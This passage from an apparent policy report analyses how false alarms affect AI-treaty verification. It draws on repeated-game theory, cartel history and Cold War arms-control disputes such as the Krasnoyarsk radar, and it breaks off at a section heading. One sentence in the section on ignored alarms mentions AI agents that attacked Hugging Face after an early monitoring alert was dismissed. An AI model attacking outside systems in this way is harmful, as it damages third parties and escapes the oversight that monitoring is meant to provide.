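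The rule assumes that the verifier must decide on the evidence it has, but the verifier can often wait for more. If an easy second check would either raise the probability of a violation from 7% to 86.5% or lower it to 1.6%, running the check is usually better than acting on the 7%. Waiting becomes riskier when a violation could be complete within weeks.

Governments could also count the same danger twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the original rule fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. A treaty that banned "dangerous" training runs would have the same problem, because the probability of a violation would already include the probability of harm. A government that gave a missed violation less weight because harm was uncertain would set its threshold too high. A limit on the number of operations avoids this, because whether a developer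 exceeded the limit is a separate question from how much damage would follow.

The hardest disagreements will be about how bad each kind of error would be. Some people believe that a secret project to build superintelligence could end in human extinction. If they consider a missed violation nine times as bad as a mistaken strike, then under the same formula they should strike whenever the probability of a violation is above 10%. Two governments could therefore agree on a 30% chance of a violation, and one would send inspectors while the other prepared an attack.

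## How can false alarms end an agreement that nobody has broken?

A government deciding whether to act on a single alarm can weigh the harm of a wrong accusation against the harm of a missed violation. Parties to a treaty face that choice repeatedly, and each adjusts its conduct to how the others responded last time. An agreement can therefore collapse even though every party wanted it to last and none of them cheated. Much of the theory comes from economists who study price-fixing cartels, because firms in a cartel also can't fully check whether the others are keeping their promises.

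### If one alarm ends everything

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats. Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI training. The table gives what each gains in a quarter of a year, with state A's gain first:

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
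| A violates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game lasted one quarter, both states would violate the agreement and get 1 each instead of 3. If they expect to play for years, the prospect of losing future cooperation may lead both to comply. The harshest threat is never to cooperate again after one violation. This is a trigger strategy, in which a party cooperates until it sees a bad signal and then punishes the other, either for a set time or for ever.

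The threat of permanent punishment does little harm if every signal is accurate, because nobody ever has to carry it out. But if false alarms occur, the first one that the other side believes ends the agreement. If the chance of that is 2% each quarter, the agreement has about a 45% chance of surviving ten years (0.98⁴⁰). If each state has its own 2% chance of believing a false alarm about the other, the figure falls to 20%. For the agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, believed false alarms would have to occur only about once a century on average.

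Most false alarms would never get that far, because someone would investigate and clear them. But in the earlier example of 200 data centres, the verifier got 24 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of failing to clear one at 2% a quarter, its staff would have to clear all but about one in 300.

### Punishing for a limited time

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that have secretly agreed to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated, or only that customers are buying less. In the model, the firms respond to a very low price with a price war, then go back to cooperating.

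Two formulas describe a simplified version. Let R be what a party gains from each period of cooperation, and let a period of punishment be worth 0. Punishment lasts L periods. The discount factor δ is the value a party places on a gain next period relative to the same gain now, so δ = 0.98 means that next period's gain is worth 2% less. The false-alarm rate is q.

An honest party gets R now. Next period there is probably no alarm, and it is back where it started. With probability q there is an alarm, and it must first sit through L periods with nothing. If V is the total value of being in the agreement, then

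V = R + δ(1 − q)V + δqδ^L V,

which rearranges to

V = R / [1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^L)].

Now suppose that cheating for one period gains an extra g and raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. An alarm costs the cheater (1 − δ^L)V, because it has to wait for cooperation to resume. Cheating doesn't pay if

g ≤ δ(p − q)(1 − δ^L)V.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Periods are quarterly, R = 1, δ = 0.98, and the chance of an alarm is 2% if a party is honest and 50% if it is cheating.

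| Length of punishment | Value of the agreement (V) | Largest gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 quarter | 49.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 46.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 41.3 | 4.2 |
| For ever | 25.3 | 11.9 |

If a party gains as much from cheating for one quarter as from cooperating for one and a half quarters, a one-year punishment is enough to deter cheating. Permanent punishment would also deter it, but false alarms would then destroy about half the value of the agreement. The parties do best with the shortest punishment that makes cheating unprofitable.

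The difference p − q matters because it is how much cheating raises the chance of punishment. A party that will probably be punished anyway has little reason to comply. If the check raised an alarm for 5% of cheats instead of 50%, even permanent punishment would deter cheating only when the gain was below 0.74, which is less than the value of one quarter's cooperation. Harsher penalties are therefore a poor substitute for more accurate checks.

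The false alarm rate matters as well as the gap between p and q. A verifier that raises an alarm for 95% of cheats and 47% of honest parties has the same gap as one with rates of 50% and 2%. But with a one-year punishment, V is 17.9 for the first verifier and 46.5 for the second, because honest parties spend much more of their time punishing each other under the first. This also weakens the threat of losing the agreement, since the parties have less to lose.

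### Why someone must pay for a false alarm

If the punishment is long enough, nobody in this model cheats, so every alarm is false. All the parties know this, but they must still carry out the punishment.

Both sides need to expect that some alarms will be punished, even when violations are rare. If they expected every alarm to be excused because violations are rare, cheating would carry no penalty, and violations would stop being rare. The thresholds for acting on a single alarm give a different result because they consider only what a response would achieve once the alarm has happened. Punishing an innocent party does no good at that point, so a near-zero probability of a violation would justify almost nothing.

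Both parties will also be tempted to skip the punishment after an alarm, since it harms them both. A treaty could make skipping it harder by fixing the consequence in advance, preferably one that implies no guilt. For example, a data centre with an unexplained gap of 6% might lose some of its permitted training for the next quarter, whether or not anybody suspected its owner of cheating. An innocent government could accept this loss more easily than a public accusation.

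Real parties can also investigate alarms, which the model leaves out. A good investigation clears many honest parties and few cheats, so it lowers q much more than p. Only the alarms that remain unexplained would then need a consequence.

The verifier's alarm limit also affects how much honest parties lose to penalties. In the earlier example, an honest data centre's unexplained gap varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2% of capacity, and a violation added 6%. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance that a violation triggers an alarm, and q the chance of a false alarm. Ignoring discounting, a penalty deters cheating if it is at least g / (p − q). With the smallest such penalty, honest parties lose an average of g × q / (p − q) at each check.

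| Gap that raises an alarm | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the cheat's gain | Average loss to an honest party, as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 19% |
| 4% | 1.2 | 2.8% |
| 6% | 2.0 | 0.27% |
| 8% | 6.3 | 0.02% |

Imposing a severe penalty only when the evidence is very clear therefore harms honest parties much less than imposing a mild penalty on weak evidence. This works only if a severe enough penalty is available and the parties can tolerate missed violations. With a limit of 6%, the check misses half of them. That may be acceptable if a violation gives the violator a small advantage each quarter, but not if it could decide the whole contest.

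### Retaliation that echoes

Tit-for-tat is a more familiar strategy than a fixed punishment. A player starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last time. It is simple and punishes cheating at once, but a single mistake can set off a long cycle of retaliation.

Suppose both states comply in the first quarter, but B wrongly sees a violation by A. In the second quarter B retaliates, while A, having seen B comply, complies again. In the third quarter A retaliates in response, while B, having seen A comply, returns to compliance. From then on they take turns retaliating, each believing that it is only responding to the other. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each state averages 2.5 a quarter instead of 3.

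A second false alarm during this exchange can make both states retaliate in the same quarter. If the checks never miss a real violation, each state will then correctly see the other violating and keep retaliating. Two false alarms can therefore end cooperation permanently, as a single one does under permanent punishment. An occasional missed violation could restart cooperation.

Generous tit-for-tat stops the echo by forgiving some apparent violations at random. With these payoffs the largest safe rate of forgiveness is one third. A state that cheats once and then goes back to complying gains 2 in the first quarter, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the other retaliates in the next quarter, it loses 3, because it gets 0 instead of 3. If the other forgives with probability f, the average loss is 3(1 − f), so cheating doesn't pay as long as

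3(1 − f) ≥ 2, or f ≤ 1/3.

A state that cheats every quarter would average 5f + 1(1 − f), which is at most 3 when f is no more than one half. The first limit, one third, is lower, so it is the one that applies. It drops slightly if states discount the future. When f is one third, a false alarm leads on average to two acts of retaliation before a state lets one pass.

Too much forgiveness encourages cheating. If B forgave half of A's violations, A could cheat every other quarter. It would get 5 when it cheated and an average of 1.5 when it complied. That is an average of 3.25 per quarter, more than the 3 it would get by always complying. B would average only 2.

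A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to forgive a treaty violation, but it could get much the same result by always responding with about two thirds of the force. Announcing that the first incident will go unpunished wouldn't work, because a rational rival would then commit one violation deliberately.

Contrition is another way to end a feud. A party that knows it broke the rule, even by accident, accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. If a laboratory exceeds a computation cap because of a crashed training run, its government could keep complying while the other side stops for a quarter, after which both would cooperate again. This doesn't encourage cheating, because the violator still suffers the retaliation.

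But contrition depends on both sides agreeing on who was at fault. In a false alarm, the accused believes it did nothing wrong and the accuser believes it was cheated, so neither sees a reason to be contrite. If the accuser later learns of its mistake, it can accept a round of retaliation for punishing an innocent party. Contrition therefore works better for accidental breaches than for false alarms, unless the investigation can persuade the side that was wrong.

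### When each side sees different evidence

In Green and Porter's model, every firm sees the same price. Rival states would have some shared evidence, such as readings from jointly tested instruments, but each would also have its own satellites and informants. If state A's intelligence service reports a violation by state B and A suspends its compliance, B may not know why. B would then respond to what looks like an unprovoked breach.

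The parties could try to prevent this by telling each other what they have seen, but each may have a reason to lie. A party may invent an accusation if it would benefit from making one. It may also keep quiet about real evidence if an accusation would set off a punishment that hurts both sides.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, showed that players can still cooperate if they report their private evidence publicly. If there are at least three players and they are patient enough, they can sustain essentially any outcome that all of them prefer to the breakdown of cooperation. Two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, also found that public reports could restore cooperation.

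The third player helps because the accuser no longer has to gain from the accusation. A rule can make A's penalty depend on what B and C report, and B's payoff depend on C's report instead of B's, so that B gains nothing by lying. With only two players, anything taken from A either goes to B, which gives B a reason to accuse, or is lost to both.

Compte's remedy is for players to delay revealing what they have seen, which reduces the losses from false alarms. Suppose, as before, that the alarm rate is 2% for an honest party and 50% for a cheat, and that there is no discounting. If the parties compare evidence every quarter, the penalty must be about twice the gain from cheating, and an honest party loses an average of about 4% of that gain to false alarms each quarter. If they compare evidence every six months and punish only when both quarters produced an alarm, an honest party has the same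 average loss every six months instead of every quarter.

The evidence has to stay secret until the six months are over, because a party that learned the first quarter had produced no alarm would know it could cheat in the second without penalty.

But somebody who cheats in only one of the two quarters faces just a 1% chance of punishment, so the penalty has to be over 100 times the gain to deter them. The theory makes the penalty large enough by assuming that players are very patient, so losing future cooperation is an enormous loss to them. Governments that face elections, or that expect AI to transform the world within a few years, probably aren't that patient. Delay would also be dangerous if a violator could finish a forbidden model before the next exchange of evidence.

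The three-player result is more promising for AI. An agreement between the United States and China would be close to the two-player case, but other states or an international inspectorate could supply independent reports. A group of laboratories would already have enough members. But the rule only ensures that lying brings no advantage within the agreement. A government might still lie to justify sanctions it already wanted, or to protect a domestic industry.

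These theorems also show only that cooperation is possible. The same players could fail to cooperate for ever, and that would be stable too.

### What people did in a noisy laboratory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people handle such mistakes. They paid 384 volunteers at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers. After each round, the same pair had a 7/8 chance of playing again, so games averaged about eight rounds. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not whether it had reversed their partner's.

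A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was in theory the only stable strategy, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. They cooperated in 49–61% of rounds when the benefit was larger. These figures come from the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience.

The sessions with the largest benefit also varied the rate of mistakes:

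| Chance that the computer reversed a move | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People who knew that mistakes happened were slower to punish, and many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation didn't fall at the lower error rate, but at the higher rate it was about a quarter lower than in the sessions without errors, despite the extra patience.

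Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how well each would have done against the others. With the largest benefit and the higher error rate, the best strategy anyone used was to be patient and retaliate only after two defections in a row. It earned about 41% more than always defecting and 24% more than permanent punishment after one defection. With the smallest benefit, the same strategy earned less than half as much as always defecting.

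But some players could have exploited this patience. When the benefit was largest, a player who defected in the first round and then played the same patient strategy would have earned 0.2% more than one who was patient throughout. A similar strategy would have earned about 5% more when the benefit was 4. Players seem to have rarely used these strategies, but states with professional negotiators might find them faster than students in a 90-minute laboratory session.

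The main result seems solid. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

It is less clear how well this applies to AI agreements. The mistakes in the experiment were accidental breaches, not false alarms. When the computer reversed a move, the partner lost the benefit and both players saw the same result, so only the intention was in doubt. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a laboratory that exceeds a cap by accident than to one whose chips ran slowly for innocent reasons. The error rate was also known, the stakes were low, with average earnings of $22, and every new partner was a stranger. A state, by contrast, has one long relationship with its main rival and may have to defend its patience to a hostile parliament.

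### What railroads and cartels did

Cartels offer evidence with larger stakes. In the 1880s, a group of American railroads called the Joint Executive Committee set prices for carrying grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and gave each company a share of the traffic, which was legal at the time. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) analysed 328 weeks of prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886 and rejected the hypothesis that changes in costs and demand alone explained the movements in price. The data fitted better if the railroads had switched between cooperating and competing.

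Porter estimated that the railroads cooperated in 246 of the 328 weeks, including all of 1880 and 1883 but only half of 1881 and 1885. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared this estimate with two other records. Reports in the trade press and a Chicago newspaper implied 203 weeks of cooperation, and an 1893 Senate report implied 251. Researchers still can't say exactly when the agreement was in force, even with published prices and more than a century of hindsight.

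The repeated recoveries fit the idea of temporary punishment, but a price war was a false alarm only if real cheating hadn't set it off. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, used four measures to look for signs of cheating in the companies' market shares, and found little evidence that such signs had started the wars. Unexpected changes in demand seemed to start them, which gave Green and Porter's theory some support. Using grain prices, Mariuzzo and Walsh similarly found that the railroads stopped cooperating after surprises in the New York market, not after one company took an unusual share of the traffic.

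These look like false alarms in the sense that no railroad had caused the surprise. But the prices don't show what the managers suspected. A sudden change in the market also gives companies a reason to renegotiate how they divide the profits, and a failed negotiation can look much like a punishment.

Wider evidence suggests that this happens often. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies of cartels. In their nineteen industry case studies, secret cheating ended fewer than 10% of cartel episodes, while bargaining problems ended about a quarter and new competitors just over a third. Broader surveys attributed 24% to 59% of breakdowns to internal causes, but these figures combined cheating with disagreement. The samples are also far from random, since researchers often know about illegal cartels only because prosecutors caught them.

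Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels preferred to invest in information instead of relying on price wars. Sugar refiners in one American cartel could answer accusations at their trade association, the Sugar Institute, by disputing the facts or pointing out a flaw in the accuser's reasoning. Refiners did break the rules, but outside the South the others ignored or matched the violation without abandoning the whole agreement. A cartel of citric acid producers shared monthly sales figures in the 1990s. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to compensate the next year by buying from a company that had sold less than its quota, so overselling did not lead to a price war.

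Shared rules can also change how firms interpret the same signal. American steel producers had a government-approved code from 1933 to 1935. Levenstein and Suslow cite research suggesting that, while the code was in force, the producers did not mistake unexpected falls in demand for cheating. After it ended, they apparently responded to such falls with temporary punishments, though they went on cooperating.

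Some parts of the theory do hold outside the railroads. Levenstein studied the internal records of a cartel of bromine producers from 1885 to 1914 in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*. The firms' information, patience and ability to design rewards and punishments all affected how well they colluded, much as repeated-game models predict.

For AI agreements, the most useful lesson from cartels is probably that lasting cooperation needs an organisation that can explain anomalies and adjust the terms. A dispute that looks like a false alarm may be about a limit that new chips or algorithms have made unfair to one side. Like cartel members, states and laboratories are few and watch each other for years. But a state that falls behind in AI may not be able to recover the way a firm can after losing a month's sales to a cheat.

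### Ignoring the alarm

Parties may instead stop responding to alarms after many have proved false. The agreement then formally remains in force, but cheating carries little risk. This is often called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours no longer believed him when a wolf finally came.

The evidence on public warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time. Residents also learn about a hurricane from forecasts and neighbours,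 and may judge each storm separately.

Players in the Harvard experiment became more tolerant of a first defection when they knew that the computer made mistakes, which was usually sensible. Some reported trying to exploit this tolerance by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer.

Unlike both groups, treaty inspectors check alarms as their job and can record how each one turned out. They could learn from that record to judge alarms more accurately, but they could also come to assume that there is never anything to find. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an early alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that earlier false alarms made them complacent, but a long run of harmless alerts would encourage that kind of mistake. Inspectors could guard against complacency by staging some violations and measuring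 how many their colleagues catch.

### If one violation could be decisive

In all the repeated-game models, the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating. This works only if the cheater will still need the others' cooperation afterwards. When the First World War stopped German bromine producers from exporting, Dow Chemical realised they could no longer punish it and began selling in the regions their agreement had reserved for the Germans, according to Levenstein and Suslow. A state that expected a secret AI project to give it lasting military superiority might reason the same way.

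In that case the threat of later punishment will not stop the violation, so the other parties have to stop it by responding to an alarm. Suppose a forbidden project takes four quarters, the check has a 50% chance of catching it in each quarter, and the other parties can halt it as soon as they respond. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is still 2% and that alarms are independent. The table compares responding to the first alarm with waiting for a second one in the same year.

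| Rule | Chance that an honest party faces a response in a year | Chance that a forbidden project finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the first alarm | 7.8% | 6% |
| Wait for a second alarm | 0.2% | 31% |

Waiting for a second alarm before responding, the approach that earned the most in the laboratory, makes false responses very rare, but it gives a secret project that takes four quarters a nearly one in three chance of success. If the project took only two quarters, that chance would rise to three in four.

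Temporary punishment could also do lasting harm in an AI agreement. In the simple model, when the two sides suspend cooperation for a year, each loses that year's benefits, and then they resume. But if a false alarm led both states to suspend a limit on AI training for a year, they could spend that year building the models that the limit was meant to prevent, and returning to the agreement would not undo the training.

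An agreement of this kind would work better if its responses to alarms kept the limits in place. After a first alarm, inspectors could get immediate access to the site, or its owner could pause the suspect work while they investigate. A party that failed to explain a gap could lose part of its future training allowance, as the citric acid producers gave up sales. These steps are mild enough to use on a party that is probably innocent and fast enough to interrupt a real violation. They still require a rival to let inspectors in at short notice, and a government that had decided to race for a decisive advantage would have strong reason to refuse.

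## What did arms-control consultative commissions do with disputed evidence?

Cartels lasted longer when their members could explain a suspicious figure before anyone started a price war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a body to hear such explanations after signing two nuclear weapons agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Questions about either agreement went to the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, and later treaties had similar bodies.

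### A commission that could not rule

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the two governments would use the commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They could also volunteer information to reassure each other, discuss accidental interference with each other's satellites, agree on how to dismantle surplus weapons, and consider amendments. Because the article covered ambiguous situations, a government could ask about something odd without alleging a violation.

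Much of what outsiders know about the commission's early work comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing. The committee published it six weeks after the hearing, together with a State Department report on the disputes.

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. The delegations met at least twice a year, the two commissioners took turns presiding, and either could call an extra session. The rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. But Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the senators that neither commissioner could stop a government from publishing anyway.

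*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each government analysed its own data and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The commission had no judge or inspectors, and neither government could outvote the other. A dispute ended only if the side that raised it accepted an explanation or the other side changed what it was doing.

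When intelligence agencies reported something unusual, officials from several departments reviewed it, and the president decided whether the American delegates would raise it. Graybeal defended the delay this caused, since an accusation made before all the facts were in could backfire on the accuser. He also warned that a question left unresolved for too long would undermine the agreement.

According to the CIA fact sheet *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commission first met in May 1973 and spent its first year mainly on rules for dismantling weapons. The first compliance questions came at a special session in early 1975. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, said that even after that, compliance took up only a small fraction of the commission's time. The routine work probably made awkward questions easier to raise, because a meeting was not in itself a sign of crisis.

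### Two questions from the 1970s

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviet Union six. One of the American questions turned out to be a false alarm.

In 1973 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a new design at its missile sites. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a sceptical review by an American think tank, put the number at about 150. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the Interim Agreement's ban on new fixed launchers.

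The Soviets replied that the new silos were control centres, hardened against attack, from which crews would launch missiles in other silos. The evidence fitted both accounts. Heritage reported that the new silos were cylindrical and had the same kind of suspension equipment and blow-away doors as ordinary missile silos. The two sides discussed them during 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence kept watching. In early 1977 the United States concluded that they were control centres and closed the question.

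Even Heritage thought it implausible that the Soviets would try to install 150 illegal missiles in plain view of satellites. But it complained that the State Department had not said whether the Soviets had dismantled their old control centres. If the old centres still worked, the new silos might be free for some other use.

Clearing this alarm took almost four years. The delay was tolerable because the Soviet Union already had about 1,600 permitted launchers, so 150 more would not have greatly changed the strategic balance.

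The Soviet Union asked about shelters that the United States put over its Minuteman missile silos during construction. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that hindered the other side's satellites, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. The Americans said the shelters were only meant to keep out the weather. They had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet since 1962. In 1973, the year after the signing, they switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, with between four and twelve in place at any time.

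Both sides agreed that the shelters existed, but they disputed their purpose and what the rule allowed. The exemption for existing practices was little help to the United States, because the shelters had almost quadrupled in size since the agreement. In early 1977 both governments confirmed that neither should use shelters that hindered verification, and the United States cut the size of its own by almost half while insisting that it had been complying all along.

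The Soviets said the smaller shelters still blocked their view. They raised the matter again in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, because the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for single-warhead missiles from those for missiles with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the SALT II Treaty, signed the following month, banned any shelters that impeded verification. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets had made.

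The United States had a similar complaint about a large net that the Soviets stretched over a test silo in 1977. The Soviets said the rule didn't apply, then took the net down. In both cases the accused government could remove the problem without admitting it had done anything wrong.

### Questions that ended without an answer

Some disputes ended without anyone establishing the truth. During 1973 and 1974, a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty forbade both sides to test air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". The Soviets might have been turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, or only using its radar to measure their own missile tests. The Americans had declared in 1972 that the ban did not cover radars used for measurement or range safety, and the Soviets relied on that exception.

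The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the matter. This satisfied the State Department, which judged that a usable missile defence would have needed much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system. But the halt neither proved nor refuted the original suspicion.

The evidence was clear in the dispute over the SS-19 missile, but the negotiators had failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The Interim Agreement barred the Soviets from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans announced their own definition of "heavy", which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets later deployed the SS-19, which exceeded it. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a unilateral statement could not bind the other side, and that silence did not mean agreement. The governments moved the question to the SALT II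 talks, where they wrote a definition.

The Soviets came closest to admitting a violation in 1976. They had to dismantle old launchers within four months of sending their replacements to sea on new submarines, and they missed the deadline for 41 of the old launchers. American officials had already decided to complain when the Soviets admitted the delay. The Soviets promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to hold back further submarines until then. Graybeal called the missed deadline a clear violation of the agreed procedures, and the only violation he knew of.

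A related episode suggests that an inspected party's own figures can be more accurate than its accuser's. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report that they were six submarine launchers above the level at which dismantling had to begin. The Soviets reported that they were 23 above it, and the Americans then confirmed that figure. The Soviets had already started dismantling 34 old launchers to compensate.

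At least one suspicion never reached the commission. In 1975 some people feared that the Soviets were blinding American satellites with lasers, but intelligence analysts concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. Publishing the accusation before this analysis would have been embarrassing, and the Soviets could hardly have proved that they had fired no laser.

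Buchheim claimed that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had settled American concerns. This record deserves some caution because the Carter administration was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II and deleted many passages from the published hearing. Privacy made the administration's assurances hard to check. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public would more readily believe a specific accusation without a specific answer than a general assurance that all was well.

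### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, work had been under way for several years, and cloud and long northern nights had delayed the discovery.

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. An inland radar could follow incoming missiles across the country and guide interceptors towards them. Because such radars took years to build, the rule was also meant to give each side advance notice that the other was preparing a nationwide defence. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. These figures come from the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive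 313*, which contains the instructions President Ronald Reagan approved for a 1988 review of the treaty.

The Soviets said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed radars to do anywhere. The Americans answered that its antenna pointed towards the horizon, where missiles would appear, and that it would rarely detect the satellites it was supposedly built to track.

The United States took the matter to the commission in 1983 and published its accusation in 1984. Pressure to go public had begun by 5 August 1983, when the Heritage Foundation complained in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the administration had been "strangely silent". Gertz (1985) reported in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* that American officials had used the commission to ask for construction to stop. On 18 December 1986 a British minister told the House of Lords that the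 commission's proceedings were confidential, but that the Americans had received no satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986).

Six days later a Soviet official, Katayev (1986), wrote in an internal note that the radar did contradict the treaty, because its antenna faced inland. He added that the Soviet side had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space. The note is unusually good evidence, because outsiders seldom learn what an accused government privately believed. It shows that at least part of the Soviet government knew its public defence was false nearly three years before the government abandoned it.

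The United States was right that the radar broke the rule, but probably wrong to see it as the start of a nationwide defence. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that it could direct a missile defence for much of Soviet Asia. But Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that some intelligence analysts doubted it would be much use for that. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviets built it for early warning and put it inland for convenience.

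In 1987 the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the radar site. The visitors agreed that the radar stood in the wrong place and faced the wrong way. They also doubted that it would be good at tracking satellites or managing a missile defence. In the commission, Soviet representatives eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space.

That November six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, favoured a trade to end the dispute (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). The Soviet Union would mothball Krasnoyarsk if the United States did the same with its new radars in Greenland and Britain, which the Soviets considered violations of the same article. The Americans said they were only modernising old radars. As a last resort,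 the Soviets might dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. They would leave the remaining American accusations to the commission.

In 1988 the United States nearly escalated the dispute by declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty. Powell told Reagan in July, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, that his advisers were split over whether to do so. At the treaty review in Geneva that August, American negotiators had orders to threaten a declaration of material breach, avoid technical discussion and reject any trade.

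The Soviets were more flexible in private. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review describes several private meals between William Burns, who led the American delegation, and Viktor Karpov of the Soviet foreign ministry. Karpov conceded at their first lunch that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict its beam with baffles and let Americans inspect the result, and hinted that the Soviets might even destroy it. He asked the United States not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. A few days later he said he had no authority to promise destruction, that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it, and that the two countries might run the radar together. Washington told Burns to refuse.

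The review ended on 31 August without a deal. In its closing statement, the United States said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

The Soviet Union stopped construction in October and offered to turn the site into a space research centre. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President George H. W. Bush and agreed to dismantle the radar. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had been "an open violation of ABM", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

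### What made the Soviet Union give way

The commission didn't settle the dispute, but it helped to weaken the Soviet excuse. Podvig and Woolf think it mattered that both governments understood exactly what the complaint was, even while disagreeing about whether the radar was a violation. It was also easy to show on a map that the radar was 700 kilometres from the border without exposing a secret source.

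Podvig and Woolf give more weight to politics. Gorbachev wanted nuclear disarmament, and American officials had warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START, the planned treaty to cut long-range weapons, while the radar stood. In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a reply to their paper, the Russian analyst Stefanovich emphasises a different motive. He thinks one of the main Soviet reasons for giving up the radar was to keep the United States from withdrawing from the ABM Treaty and going ahead with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. That initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles, was incompatible with the treaty.

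The 1987 paper supports Stefanovich, because the only condition it set for dismantling the radar was a promise not to withdraw. But the two explanations overlap, since keeping the radar put both the old treaty and the new one at risk. The surviving documents do not show which loss worried Gorbachev more.

American firmness probably helped, though it may also have delayed a settlement. At one meeting in 1988, an American negotiator said that the United States could not appear to give something in return for the correction of a violation, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. When a Soviet official suggested that it might be better to settle the matter under the next US administration, the American answered that dismantling the radar was the only solution and that delay could set off events that would be hard to control.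 The Soviets did wait for the next administration, and then gave up the radar without the ten-year promise they had wanted. The Americans could be patient because the unfinished radar did them little harm.

### Why the commission declined

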